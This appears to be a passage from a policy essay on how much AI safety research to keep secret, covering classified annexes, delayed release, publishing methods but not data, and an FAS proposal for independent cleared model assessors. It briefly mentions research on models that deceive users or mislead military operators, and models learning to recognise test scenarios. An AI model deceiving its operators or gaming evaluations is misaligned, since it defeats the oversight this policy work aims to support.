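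**Deception in models.** Researchers don't need weapons knowledge to study whether a model lies to its users. If they train a model to deceive, they should guard its weights, but the paper is usually safe to publish. Some might keep the test scenarios private so that later models don't learn to recognise them, but this doesn't require classification. Classification may be needed if the model is part of a military system, because an enemy could learn how to exploit a command system from a report on when it misleads its operators. Apollo Research addressed the testing of military AI systems in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025).

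**Interpretability** research studies a model's internal calculations and normally involves no hazardous information. It also resembles the basic research that the Defense Science Board wanted to keep open because it advances faster when many people work on it. MIRI and Conjecture would object that insights into how models work may also help someone build more powerful ones. But that concern applies to much of AI research, and classifying all of it would exclude most of the people who might make models safer.

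### Keeping only part of a project secret

One way to limit secrecy is to publish a summary and put the sensitive details in a classified annex, as legislators routinely do. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* gives the $81.9 billion total that the government requested for its national intelligence programme in fiscal year 2026, and has a classified annex. Agencies can also publish statistics about secret activities. *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding National Security Authorities Calendar Year 2025*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, is part of a series that has reported on the use of surveillance powers every year since 2014. The NSA could publish how many AI models it tested, how many crossed the threshold and how many releases it delayed. The weakness of a summary is that its writers choose what to include, so someone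 with access to the annex should confirm that the two agree.

Another option is to delay release. The Moynihan Commission observed that some information needs secrecy for a day and some for a generation. It proposed a ten-year limit unless an agency had a specific reason to renew the secrecy. The Defense Science Board wanted one to five years for most technical information. For AI research, an event may be a better trigger than a date. A team could release a hacking test once companies had patched the flaws in it, but a recipe for a pathogen might never be safe to publish. Release should be automatic, because agencies seldom release material otherwise. In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board was still asking, in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), for the release of interviews and an intelligence summary that the 9/11 Commission had wanted made public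 more than two decades earlier.

A team can also publish its methods and keep only its data secret. Outsiders could then examine the software, scoring rules and statistical plan, and try them on their own questions. This suits tests of models on biology and nuclear topics, where the danger is mostly in the questions and answers. It works less well when the method is a new way to bypass a model's safeguards.

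### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The remaining design brings in independent assessors who can see the secret part. Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a version of this for the classified cyber benchmark on 9 October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu's main criticism is that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors that could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

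Liu would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are institutions, usually run by universities or nonprofits, that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in Executive Order 14409 write the classified benchmark.
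2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre. The developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report that rates the model against each standard as above the threshold, below it or undetermined, and explains the method and its limits.
5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

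The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) gives a rough cost of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The centres would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of what Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres. Liu calls these staffing figures very general and hypothetical, since the department doesn't publish what comparable projects need. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each would cost between $0.7 million and $3.3 million in running costs. Even the low estimate for a year's work is twice the budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

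The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. They can't take money from the developers they assess, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund them. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still improve on the current arrangement. That seems right about errors, because a separate team would leave a written record that the director had to consider. But the public wouldn't see that record, so the plan does much less for accountability. An unclassified summary of each report would help.

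The federation has also suggested a new research centre under the Commerce Department, in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If that laboratory did the testing, the NSA's parent department would no longer fund the assessor. But the laboratory would have to build up the cleared staff and secure rooms that the existing centres already have.

Liu's other recommendation is to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models. NIST would draft them with advice from the NSA and CISA, and invite public comment. An applicant would have to:

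- show that it does important work for critical infrastructure and has a specific use for the model;
- have good enough security to protect its access;
- offer a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage;
- log its use of the model and accept responsibility for it.

A company that is a developer's customer could be chosen, but not for that reason. Liu estimates a one-time cost of $2.5 million, and less than $1 million a year for updates.

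Liu cites the cyber defence partnership that CISA set up with industry in 2021 without clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large cloud, telecoms and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later asked for more transparency. The trusted-partner criteria would reveal no exploits or test questions, so this half of the proposal could go ahead even if the government rejected the new assessors. The public-benefit criterion would be the hardest to apply, because a small water company and a large bank could both claim to meet it and officials would need some way to choose between them.
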